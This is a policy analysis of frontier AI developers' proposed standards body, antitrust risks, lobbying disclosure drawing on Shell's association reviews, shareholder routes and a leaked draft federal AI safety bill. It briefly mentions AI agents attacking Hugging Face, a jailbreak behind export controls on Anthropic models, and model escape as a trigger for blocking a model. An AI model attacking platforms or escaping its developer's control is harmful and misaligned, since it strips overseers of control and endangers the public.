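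The complaint also cites a July statement by employees of several AI companies, apparently "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

The plaintiffs accept that a company can slow down by itself and that companies can ask the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object only to a private deal. The July statement is weak evidence of one because it is mostly a request to the government. The replies to Amodei's essay are somewhat better evidence, but praising an idea on social media is very different from promising to delay a product.

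The private talks about a standards body could interest the plaintiffs' lawyers more. There is no public evidence that those talks covered the pace of development. Still, companies that lose an antitrust case pay triple damages, and even a weak case can force a company to hand over emails. Lawyers for the three companies will probably want a record of each meeting's purpose.

#### The request for a waiver

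*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had already urged regulators to issue guidance on what safety coordination they would permit. In September 2026, Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. Huamani reported that Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

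Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration was also hostile and called the companies' efforts "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). According to Law360, the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which sounds like considerably more than Amodei's narrow waiver.

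Legal writers disagree about whether AI companies need new protection from antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller takes a middle position, arguing that companies can already do more together than the debate suggests.

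In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) offered them one possible answer, that no exemption is needed because existing antitrust principles can already recognize genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The experts considered whether existing law was enough or regulators should give clearer guidance.

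Guidance would be quicker than legislation. An earlier article in Lawfare suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. But guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

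FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they asked for an antitrust waiver and more safety regulation at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The combination is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of motive, because a developer would need legal protection to coordinate whether it wanted a slower, safer race or an excuse to collude.

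The conditions a company would accept on an antitrust waiver are more revealing. Suppose the waiver covered only tests, incidents and release delays, required a government lawyer at every meeting, and expired after two years unless regulators renewed it. It would be almost useless for fixing prices but still useful for safety. A company that rejected those terms would give Ferguson's suspicion much more support.

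### How well other industries have policed themselves

The chemical industry provides the best-known warning about self-regulation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main US chemical association launched Responsible Care, a program with codes on pollution, accidents and other hazards. The association required all its members to take part, but it let them assess their own progress and didn't punish companies that fell short.

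*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal pollution data to test whether the program worked. The study followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to roughly 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the norm for its size and industry.

Participants tended to be dirtier than other firms in their industries to begin with. They didn't clean up faster than nonparticipants after the program started, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such programs are hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because poor performers can join for the good reputation and change little.

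Later research was more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared participants' plants with similar plants owned by other firms and estimated that the program raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, the same researchers found that it cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds, possibly because an explosion does great harm to a plant's owner, while ordinary pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, a voluntary code may work best when following it also protects the companies themselves.

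#### Nuclear power

US nuclear operators did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO inspects and rates each plant about every two years. For years, its president presented the ratings to the industry's assembled chief executives, which embarrassed companies with bad plants in front of their peers. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

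The number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor over roughly a year of operation, a common measure of how smoothly reactors run, fell from about seven in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The decline can't be credited entirely to INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that INPO worked partly because another serious accident at any member's plant might have turned the public against all of them. Rees also found that INPO needed the government. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. After federal regulators shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO's pressure helped force out the company's leaders.

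The Standards Authority's plan has elements of both cases:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members? | The members themselves | INPO's inspection teams | Outside evaluators and auditors |
| What happens to a poor performer? | Very little | Peer pressure, higher insurance costs and possible federal action | Undecided |
| Does a government regulator back the standards? | No, though federal pollution laws applied | Yes, in practice | No |
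| Do members compete? | Yes | Very little in INPO's early years | Intensely |

Outside checks would give the authority an advantage over the early Responsible Care program, which lacked them. What happens to one AI developer also affects the others to some extent. In his September essay, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if its own agents, not OpenAI's, had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

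Competition between AI developers is the most worrying difference from nuclear power. A developer that delays a model can lose customers within weeks, whereas a utility that shut a reactor for repairs in the 1980s didn't lose customers to a neighboring utility. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to bend a voluntary rule. Without penalties or a regulator behind it, the authority would probably achieve more on incident reporting, which burdens members little, than on delaying releases.

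### The charge that such bodies shut out competitors

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down.

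A past case gives competitors good reason to worry. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a fire safety code that many states adopted as law. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and the proposal to allow plastic conduit lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the right to petition government didn't protect this scheme, even though governments routinely adopted the code.

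Costs can exclude companies even when nobody intends it. If an outside evaluation costs $3 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.03% of it on each one, while a developer with $50 million spends 6%.

The current plan would do little of this at first. A voluntary body with no known powers can't keep anyone's model off the market, and the first assessments would fall mainly on the companies that designed them. The risk comes later, if a government writes the authority's standards into law or large customers refuse to buy from developers without its approval. Cohere and Meta would then have to follow rules that their biggest rivals had written.

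The founders could address most of the criticism before that happens. They could base the rules on what a model can do, so that small developers with less dangerous models are exempt. They could give smaller companies, open-model developers and independent experts enough votes to outnumber the founders. They could also charge fees in proportion to revenue, so that the largest companies pay for most of the testing.

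Giving up control would also make the authority better evidence of what its founders want. A developer that mainly wanted to hold back its competitors would lose more by letting them vote on the standards than one that mainly wanted safer models. The second developer would still have to accept slower decisions and the possibility that Meta or Cohere would argue for weaker tests.

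## Publishing disagreements with an association

A developer can publish its disagreements with an association whether it stays or leaves. Legislators then don't have to discover a conflict by comparing two letters, as they did with SB 53. Since the late 2010s, oil and mining companies have published comparisons of their own positions with their associations', mostly because investors asked for them.

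### What the law reveals and what it hides

Companies and associations in the US file quarterly reports on their federal lobbying. These reports list their lobbyists, the agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted, and the bills they worked on, but not which side they took. A company that lobbied for the FRONTIER Act could therefore file the same report as one that lobbied against it.

The filing that registers a new client can be even vaguer. In its *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for Anthropic, the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid described the work as "Issues relating to safety, development and use of artificial intelligence." The form includes lobbyists' past government jobs, and two of the four had worked for Republican members of Congress, but it has no space for the associations Anthropic belongs to or the dues it pays.

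When an association registers to lobby, it may have to name members that help direct its lobbying and pay more than $5,000 a quarter toward it. But it can generally leave them off the form if its website lists them as members. Readers can therefore often find out which companies belong, but not how much each one pays.

Under tax law, an association must either send members a notice of what share of their dues goes to lobbying, which they can't deduct as a business expense, or pay a 21% tax on that money. The tax on $4 million of lobbying would be $840,000. The notice gives a single percentage for state and federal lobbying combined, so a member can't tell how much went to fighting a safety law and how much to lobbying for a tax credit.

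Only members receive the notice, but outsiders can usually estimate the average share from the total dues and lobbying costs on an association's public tax return.

Massachusetts goes further by requiring lobbyists to report whether they supported, opposed or were neutral on each bill. But they report only twice a year. Their filings for the second half of 2026 aren't due until mid-January, after the session in which legislators are deciding on the independent evaluations ends on January 5.

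The EU's Transparency Register covers organizations that lobby EU institutions. Registrants list the EU proposals they follow, the associations they belong to and a range for their annual lobbying costs. They don't have to state their position on a proposal or the dues they pay to each association. For 2017, Shell reported lobbying costs of $7.87 million in the US and between €4.5 million and €4.749 million in the EU. Nobody could have learned from either figure that Shell supported a price on carbon while one of its American associations opposed it.

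### What the developers publish

Anthropic isn't known to publish a list of the associations it belongs to, the dues it pays them or its disagreements with them. It does publish similar information, such as a list of its voluntary safety commitments and what it has done about them. It also announced and explained a second donation to Public First Action, which brought its total to $40 million in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*.

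Even those disclosures have had gaps. The public learned about the restriction on the first gift only when a spokesperson answered a question from Transformer. Anthropic's departure from ITI also became public through the press, and the explanation Curi quoted came from ITI.

OpenAI published its general disclaimer about outside political groups in June. It is unconfirmed whether the company lists its memberships or dues anywhere. Google and Microsoft, which have been publicly traded for decades, have published lists of associations they support. It is also unconfirmed whether their current lists include the dues for each association or any disagreement over AI bills.

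A list of memberships alone would still be useful, because an observer could check it against the associations' letters. A general disclaimer is less useful because a legislator can't tell from it which letter to discount.

### Shell's 2019 review

Alignment reviews by companies in other industries are the best-developed precedent for an AI developer. The mining company BHP published one in 2017 after a shareholder campaign and left the World Coal Association the following year. Shell published its own in April 2019 after requests from institutional investors and campaign groups.

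Shell's *Industry Associations Climate Review* (2019) covered 19 of the hundreds of associations Shell companies belonged to. Shell chose them because investors and campaigners had raised concerns about their climate positions, and because they operated where Shell did a lot of business. Shell examined their public positions over the previous five years on four subjects: the goal of the Paris Agreement, carbon pricing, support for low-carbon technologies, and the role of natural gas. If an association had no position on a subject, Shell didn't automatically count that as a conflict.

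Shell then put each association into one of three categories:

| Category | Associations | What Shell planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | Keep working with them |
| Some misalignment | 9 | Publish differences, argue from inside, lobby separately, or reconsider its membership |
| Material misalignment | 1 | Let its membership lapse in 2020 |

The one material conflict was with American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), which represents US refiners. AFPM hadn't endorsed the Paris goal and opposed carbon pricing. It also supported a federal plan to weaken fuel economy standards, which Shell opposed. Shell had a seat on AFPM's board and valued what it learned there about preventing industrial accidents, but decided these benefits didn't outweigh the conflict.

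Axios' *Shell will leave lobbying group in climate policy split* (2019) treated Shell's departure as a sign that some large oil companies, mostly based in Europe, were moving faster on climate than the rest of the industry. Bloomberg News' commentary *Shell just sent lobbyists a message on climate change* (2019) called the move significant but closer to a slingshot than a cannon. That seems fair, since Shell stayed in the American Petroleum Institute (API), the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce, all of which it had rated as partly misaligned.

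The review was more useful about the associations Shell stayed in. It disclosed, for example, that Shell had supported a 2016 federal rule on methane leaks while API said none was needed. By 2017 both wanted to reform the rule instead of repealing it. Shell described this as convergence and said it had been a good influence inside its associations. Readers have only Shell's word for that influence, but they can check the two positions.

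### How a review can hide a conflict

Shell's review was unusually detailed for its time, and it still shows most of the ways in which a weaker one could mislead.

The main problem is that Shell set no clear line between "some" and "material" misalignment. It considered whether an association undermined its positions, whether the two disagreed about a principle or only a particular proposal, and whether the association was changing. These questions are sensible but don't produce a definite answer. AFPM and the American Chemistry Council both sued over the same federal limits on power plant emissions, and Shell left only AFPM. Treating them differently is defensible, since the council hadn't opposed carbon pricing. But a company that wanted to keep a valuable membership could use the same criteria to avoid ever calling a conflict material.

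Shell also conducted the review itself, choosing the associations, the four subjects and the grades. One subject was natural gas, which Shell sells, so an association could improve its rating by promoting one of Shell's products. An AI developer could do something similar by counting an association's support for a single national rulebook as agreement on safety.

Another weakness of any yearly review is its timing. Shell published its account of the methane dispute about three years after the dispute began. Investors could still use the account to judge the company, but it came too late for officials deciding in 2016 whether API spoke for all its members.

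Finally, a company can list the same conflicts repeatedly. Shell's *Industry Associations Climate Review 2021* (2021) found some misalignment with seven associations, including, for the second time, API, the Chamber and the manufacturers' association. Shell stayed in all three because it saw evidence that their positions were changing and thought it could do more good inside. The Chamber's 2021 endorsement of a market-based approach to cutting emissions partly supported this view. But the French oil company Total, with much the same record to consider, left API that January over its climate positions. Without a deadline, Shell could keep listing the same conflicts and use the same reasoning to stay.

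### What outside assessments have found

InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate policy, checks what companies publish against what they and their associations do. It gathers consultation responses, social media posts and press reports, and compares them with outside benchmarks instead of its own view of good policy. InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* explains that the think tank uses evidence from the past five years and gives the most weight to the newest.

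InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of the world's largest companies report something about their own climate lobbying, but only 15% do so completely and accurately. Nearly 90% offer little or no meaningful information about lobbying through associations and other indirect channels.

InfluenceMap also assesses companies for Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to change. It scores the accuracy of a company's disclosures separately from the quality of its review process, so a company can't get full marks for a good process that produces a misleading report. InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* found that just 1% of the 165 companies (one or two) published a detailed and accurate account in 2024, the same share as in 2023.

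The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on sustainability, drew a similar distinction when it assessed oil and gas companies. Its *Policy engagement* gave a weight of 1% to whether a company had a policy for dealing with associations that oppose climate measures, and 2% to whether the company sat on the boards of such associations or funded them.

It is harder to tell whether publishing changes anything. InfluenceMap's *Climate Positive Investors Are Driving Progress on Corporate Policy Engagement* (2025) credits investor pressure with several improvements in companies' actual lobbying in 2024, including a 5% fall in the number it rated as misaligned. InfluenceMap supplies the data for the investors' campaign, so it isn't a neutral judge of the campaign's success. It also acknowledges that the progress on disclosure came mainly from companies that already lobbied for policies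 in line with climate science.

That pattern suggests reviews are better at identifying sincere companies than at reforming insincere ones, which is still useful for judging a company's dissent.

Investors have also tried to define what a good review contains. In 2022, a group that included the Church of England Pensions Board launched the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying. Its 14 indicators include board oversight, regular reviews of associations and action on conflicts found in those reviews. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Leaders, 2024* (2024) used criteria that broadly match the standard and recognized 41 companies worldwide.

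AI policy has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement, so nobody can yet judge a developer's lobbying against a goal that most governments have accepted. A review could only check whether the developer's stated positions match those of its associations, not whether the positions are good. A developer that wanted weak laws would pass if all its associations wanted them too.

### A procedure for an AI developer

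An AI developer could avoid most of the problems in Shell's review with a fairly simple procedure:

1. **List every membership.** Include each association that lobbies on technology, the date of joining, any board or committee seats, the dues, and the lobbying share from the tax notice. A developer that doesn't want to publish exact dues could use ranges, as the EU register does for spending. It shouldn't choose which associations to include.
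2. **State positions before votes.** Name the bill, the version and the changes the company wants. If it has no position on a major safety bill, it should record that too, because a company can otherwise avoid every conflict by staying silent.
3. **Record each conflict under a fixed rule.** One workable rule is that a conflict exists when an association asks officials to reject, delay or weaken a provision that the company publicly supports. The conflict is serious if the provision concerns catastrophic risk and the association has written, testified or sued about it.
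4. **Name an action and a deadline.** The company might ask for neutrality within 14 days, or before the next committee vote if that comes sooner. If the association refuses, the company tells the bill's author in writing that the association doesn't speak for it.
5. **Limit repeats.** If the same serious conflict appears in a second yearly review, the company gives up its committee seats or leaves. If it does neither, its board publishes the reason and a new date.
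6. **Publish yearly, and sooner when a vote is near.** An outside reviewer checks the list against the tax notices and the associations' public letters.

SB 53 shows why the yearly report isn't enough. The governor signed the bill three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it, so a review published that December would have reached legislators more than two months too late. A sentence in the support letter stating the disagreement would have reached them in time.

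An entry for that conflict might look like this, using only what is publicly known:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Association | TechNet |
| Date Anthropic joined | By October 1, 2024; exact date unknown |
| Member at the time | Probably |
| Board or committee seats in 2025 | Unknown |
| Dues and lobbying share | Unknown |
| Bill and version | SB 53, after the September 5, 2025 amendments |
| Anthropic's position | Support (September 8) |
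| TechNet's position | Oppose unless amended |
| Main points in dispute | Time to fix violations, reporting deadlines, trade secrets, whistleblower rules |
| Serious under the rule above? | Yes |
| What Anthropic asked TechNet to do | Unknown |
| Deadline given to TechNet | Unknown |
| Did Anthropic tell legislators that TechNet didn't speak for it? | Not in its support letter; otherwise unknown |
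| Result | Became law in September 2025 |
| Further action on the membership | Unknown |

Anthropic must already know what belongs in nearly all the unknown fields. The most revealing field is what it asked TechNet to do. If Anthropic had pressed TechNet, it could enter the request and its date. Otherwise it would have to admit that it hadn't or invent an answer that TechNet's staff would know was false.

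An association may be less willing to concede once a disagreement is public, which is why the procedure begins with a private request and a short deadline. Other members may also speak less freely in front of a developer that publishes its disagreements. The developer can reduce this risk by reporting only its own requests and the association's public positions, and leaving out what other members said in committee.

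A company could also follow every step and still choose weak positions or trivial requests. An outside reviewer could confirm that the entries were accurate, but readers would have to judge whether the company had asked for anything that mattered.

### Whether shareholders could demand a review

Investors pushed Shell into its review. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They could ask for a yearly alignment review through a shareholder proposal, which investors vote on at the company's annual meeting.

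A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot they send to all shareholders. To qualify, an investor must have held at least $25,000 of voting stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Constantin (2026) reported an opening price of $111.50 in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. At that price, $25,000 would buy about 225 shares. Someone who bought them that day couldn't submit a proposal until November 2027, so shareholders would probably first vote on a new investor's proposal in 2028. People who held voting shares before the listing might qualify sooner.

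The rule may not last that long. On September 16, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind it and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. The SEC believes the rule exceeds its authority and has discouraged states from writing their own rules. McRitchie (2026) reported in *Lobby Day* that the comment period closed on November 20 and that the final vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season. The SEC estimates that ending the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal.

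McRitchie, a shareholder advocate who opposes the change, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research linking successful proposals on corporate governance to higher share prices. That research is a reasonable argument for keeping the rule, but it offers little evidence about proposals on lobbying, whose benefits may go mostly to people who own no shares.

Two related changes would make it harder to campaign without the rule. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would let management use other shareholders' proxies to vote against a proposal that the company left off its ballot but an investor raised at the meeting anyway, unless those shareholders had opted out. The SEC also wants to abolish the filings investors use to publish letters urging others to vote a certain way. The process is already less predictable,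 because in November 2025 SEC staff stopped answering most companies' requests to exclude proposals, and more disputes now go to court.

Even if the rule survives, Anthropic's founders could defeat any proposal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held by a company the founders own. If 60% of the remaining votes supported an alignment review and the founders opposed it, the proposal would get about 30% of the total. That total would make the proposal look like a clear failure even though most of the other votes supported it, so readers should work out how the other shareholders voted.

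Shareholder proposals usually aren't binding, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously, as Attanayake (2026) noted in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*. At most companies, part of that pressure comes from the possibility that annoyed investors will vote against directors. Anthropic's outside investors can't make that threat effectively because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and the founders' share can decide the other seats.

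The trust may be a more promising route than a shareholder vote. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the company and to be experts in fields such as AI safety and public policy. They elect a majority of the board, and those directors could order an alignment review without waiting for a shareholder proposal. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That report would be a natural place to explain what Anthropic's associations lobbied for with its dues.

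## Whether costly dissent can still be self-serving

Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a group that campaigns against some of ITI's positions, and it has left ITI. A skeptic could agree that both acts were expensive but still think they prove nothing, because Anthropic might expect to earn the money back from the laws it wants. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made roughly this charge in October 2025, when he accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) made a similar argument in December, noting that Amodei had again asked Washington to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier developer.

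The skeptic's argument has four steps:

1. A leading developer already does most of what the proposed rules require, so they would cost it little.
2. The rules would cost its rivals more.
3. The developer would gain business from those rivals, so the law would pay for itself.
4. A company that cared only about profit would therefore support the law too, so its support proves nothing about its motives.

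If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows. An insincere company would lose nothing by endorsing the law, so the endorsement couldn't distinguish it from a sincere company. But the first three steps are true of some rules and false of others.

### Two ways to profit from a rule

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if its competitors' costs rise even more, an effect the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983 as "raising rivals' costs." Suppose a rule adds $2 per customer to a large firm's costs and $6 per customer to its smaller rivals' costs. If the rivals pass on part of the increase and the market price rises by $4, the large firm makes $2 more per customer than before.

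A small coal company made this kind of accusation in the 1965 Supreme Court case *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*. It alleged that operators of large, mechanized mines had agreed to high union wages partly because smaller operators, who needed more workers per ton, couldn't afford them.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Capture can also leave an industry with rules too weak to restrain it.

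A company can serve its own interests by asking for expensive duties that smaller competitors struggle to meet or, if it mainly fears its regulator, by asking for light duties and a regulator with little power. Critics have accused Anthropic of both strategies, but evidence for one often weakens the case for the other, because a cheap audit requirement does little to raise rivals' costs.

Amodei rejects the capture charge. In a long December post, printed in Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), he wrote that he had studied the economics of capture while working on SB 1047. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes almost no sense. He doesn't explain why in the post, so the details of the rules are better evidence than his conclusion.

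### Whether the rules are cheap for a leader

The first step of the argument is largely true of SB 53, since Anthropic described the bill as formalizing what it and other developers already did. Anthropic could afford even much stricter testing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. If an outside evaluation cost $3 million, three a year would cost $9 million, a little over an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

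Delays could cost far more than evaluators' fees. If a regulator held back a new model for four weeks and Anthropic lost 2% of its revenue during that time, the delay would cost about $100 million, more than ten times as much as the three evaluations. A leading developer can therefore support mandatory testing at little risk to itself while opposing any real power for regulators to act on the results.

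A company's existing practice also isn't a reliable guide to how much a law would burden it, because the company can abandon a voluntary practice. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments from its safety policy. A law requiring those pauses would have taken away that choice. A company that follows strict rules mainly for its reputation should want to remain free to stop, so supporting a law that removes this freedom is some evidence of sincerity. SB 53 removes only part of this freedom, since a developer must follow its published framework but can revise it.

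### Whether the rules burden rivals more

SB 53's revenue threshold exempts startups, and many of the rivals the law covers, such as Google and Meta, can afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic. Anthropic praised the exemption, while TechNet and its allies objected to it. A company trying to burden small competitors would have objected to it too.

But the threshold doesn't protect every smaller rival. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue would spend about 4% of it on compliance, compared with about 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate.

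Developers of open-weight models could be at a disadvantage whatever their size. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it after a bad test result, but one that has released the weights can't recall the copies. A duty to withdraw dangerous models would therefore burden Meta's open models more than Claude. A sincere regulator would also care about this difference, since a dangerous model is a larger risk when nobody can recall it.

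A law that makes rivals pay for testing Anthropic already does would also remove Anthropic's cost disadvantage. The company would gain whether or not its support was sincere, so its motive can't be inferred from the gain.

#### Chip controls

The skeptic's argument is strongest on chip exports. Keeping advanced chips out of China would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has no chip sales to lose. The restrictions might also make chips easier to get in the United States. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so even a small fall in prices could save the company a lot.

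Anthropic may well believe the security case for chip controls, but a purely commercial developer in its position would probably support them too. Its lobbying on chips, like its exit from ITI, is therefore weak evidence that it wants strict rules for itself.

### Which political costs count

Anthropic's conflicts with the Trump administration can show that it is willing to accept harm for its positions on AI law, rather than pursue easy profits, only if those positions caused the conflicts. Anthropic must also have foreseen the risk when it took a position, or kept the position after the harm became clear.

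The Pentagon designation came from a contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic risked government business over limits on how the military could use Claude. That is good evidence that it cared about those limits, but weak evidence of how much it cares about SB 53 or outside evaluations, which the dispute didn't concern.

A security finding led to the export controls of June 12, 2026. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the administration ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

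The White House was reportedly worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the government about it. A senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic replied that one narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't force a company to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly every developer from releasing new models.

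Both sides described a dispute over a security flaw, so without better evidence of retaliation, the controls shouldn't be treated as a penalty for Anthropic's lobbying. The timing is still suspicious, because Anthropic had asked Congress two days earlier not to block state AI laws. Sacks, who had accused the company of seeking regulatory capture, also defended the order.

**The warning to investors** is more directly connected to AI law. Anthropic filed its share prospectus on October 26, ten days after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic said it might face investigations,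 selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also said that it expected to continue its political advocacy.

A prospectus lists things that could go wrong, and companies have legal reasons to make the list long. So the warning is better evidence that Anthropic saw the risk than that it had already lost much. Anthropic's plan to continue despite the risk is the more useful detail.

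In the December post, Amodei claimed a more direct connection, attributing some of the hostility from parts of the government to Anthropic's work on state AI laws. He also wrote that an investor had made extreme threats in 2024 to get the company to oppose SB 1047 outright. Both would be real harms from its positions on AI law, but so far outsiders have only his account.

| Cost | Apparent cause | How much it reveals about Anthropic's position on AI law |
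|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation (February 2026) | Contract terms on military use | Little |
| Export controls (June 2026) | A possible jailbreak | Little |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Consumer protection; the agency subpoenaed OpenAI too | Little |
| Officials' criticism and the risk of selective enforcement | Public positions and advocacy | Some, but the size of the cost is unknown |
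| An investor's threat (2024) | Anthropic's refusal to oppose SB 1047 outright | Potentially a lot, if someone else confirms it |

Even when a company's dissent is what caused the cost, readers have to compare that cost with what the company stood to gain. Suppose that campaigning for a law raises the chance of a government action that would cost the company $2 billion from 10% to 15%. The added expected cost is $100 million. A purely commercial company would stay quiet if the law would bring it $50 million of its rivals' business, but would campaign if the law would bring it $200 million.

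### The leaked draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's account, which relied on three people who knew about the effort.

The draft would have set up a national system of outside evaluations. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess frontier developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

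It would have been difficult for the government to act on such a warning. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the conditions for blocking a model:

- The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
- It had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
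- The Commerce Department had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

#### What it would have done to state laws

The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among them. States could have kept their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, as well as ordinary liability for harm, but their legislatures and courts couldn't have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk.

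The draft would apparently also have overridden the evaluation requirements in a bill that the Massachusetts Senate had passed in July, if that bill became law. Anthropic had publicly supported the bill, and its own June framework had set much stricter conditions for displacing state law than the draft did.

On preemption, the draft was therefore closer to what ITI and TechNet wanted than to Anthropic's public position. But it wasn't unusual for Congress. Hashim found that its preemption provisions were mostly similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, except for the ban on states suspending models.

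#### Who objected

Hashim argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would struggle to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest, least demanding checks.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry". The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

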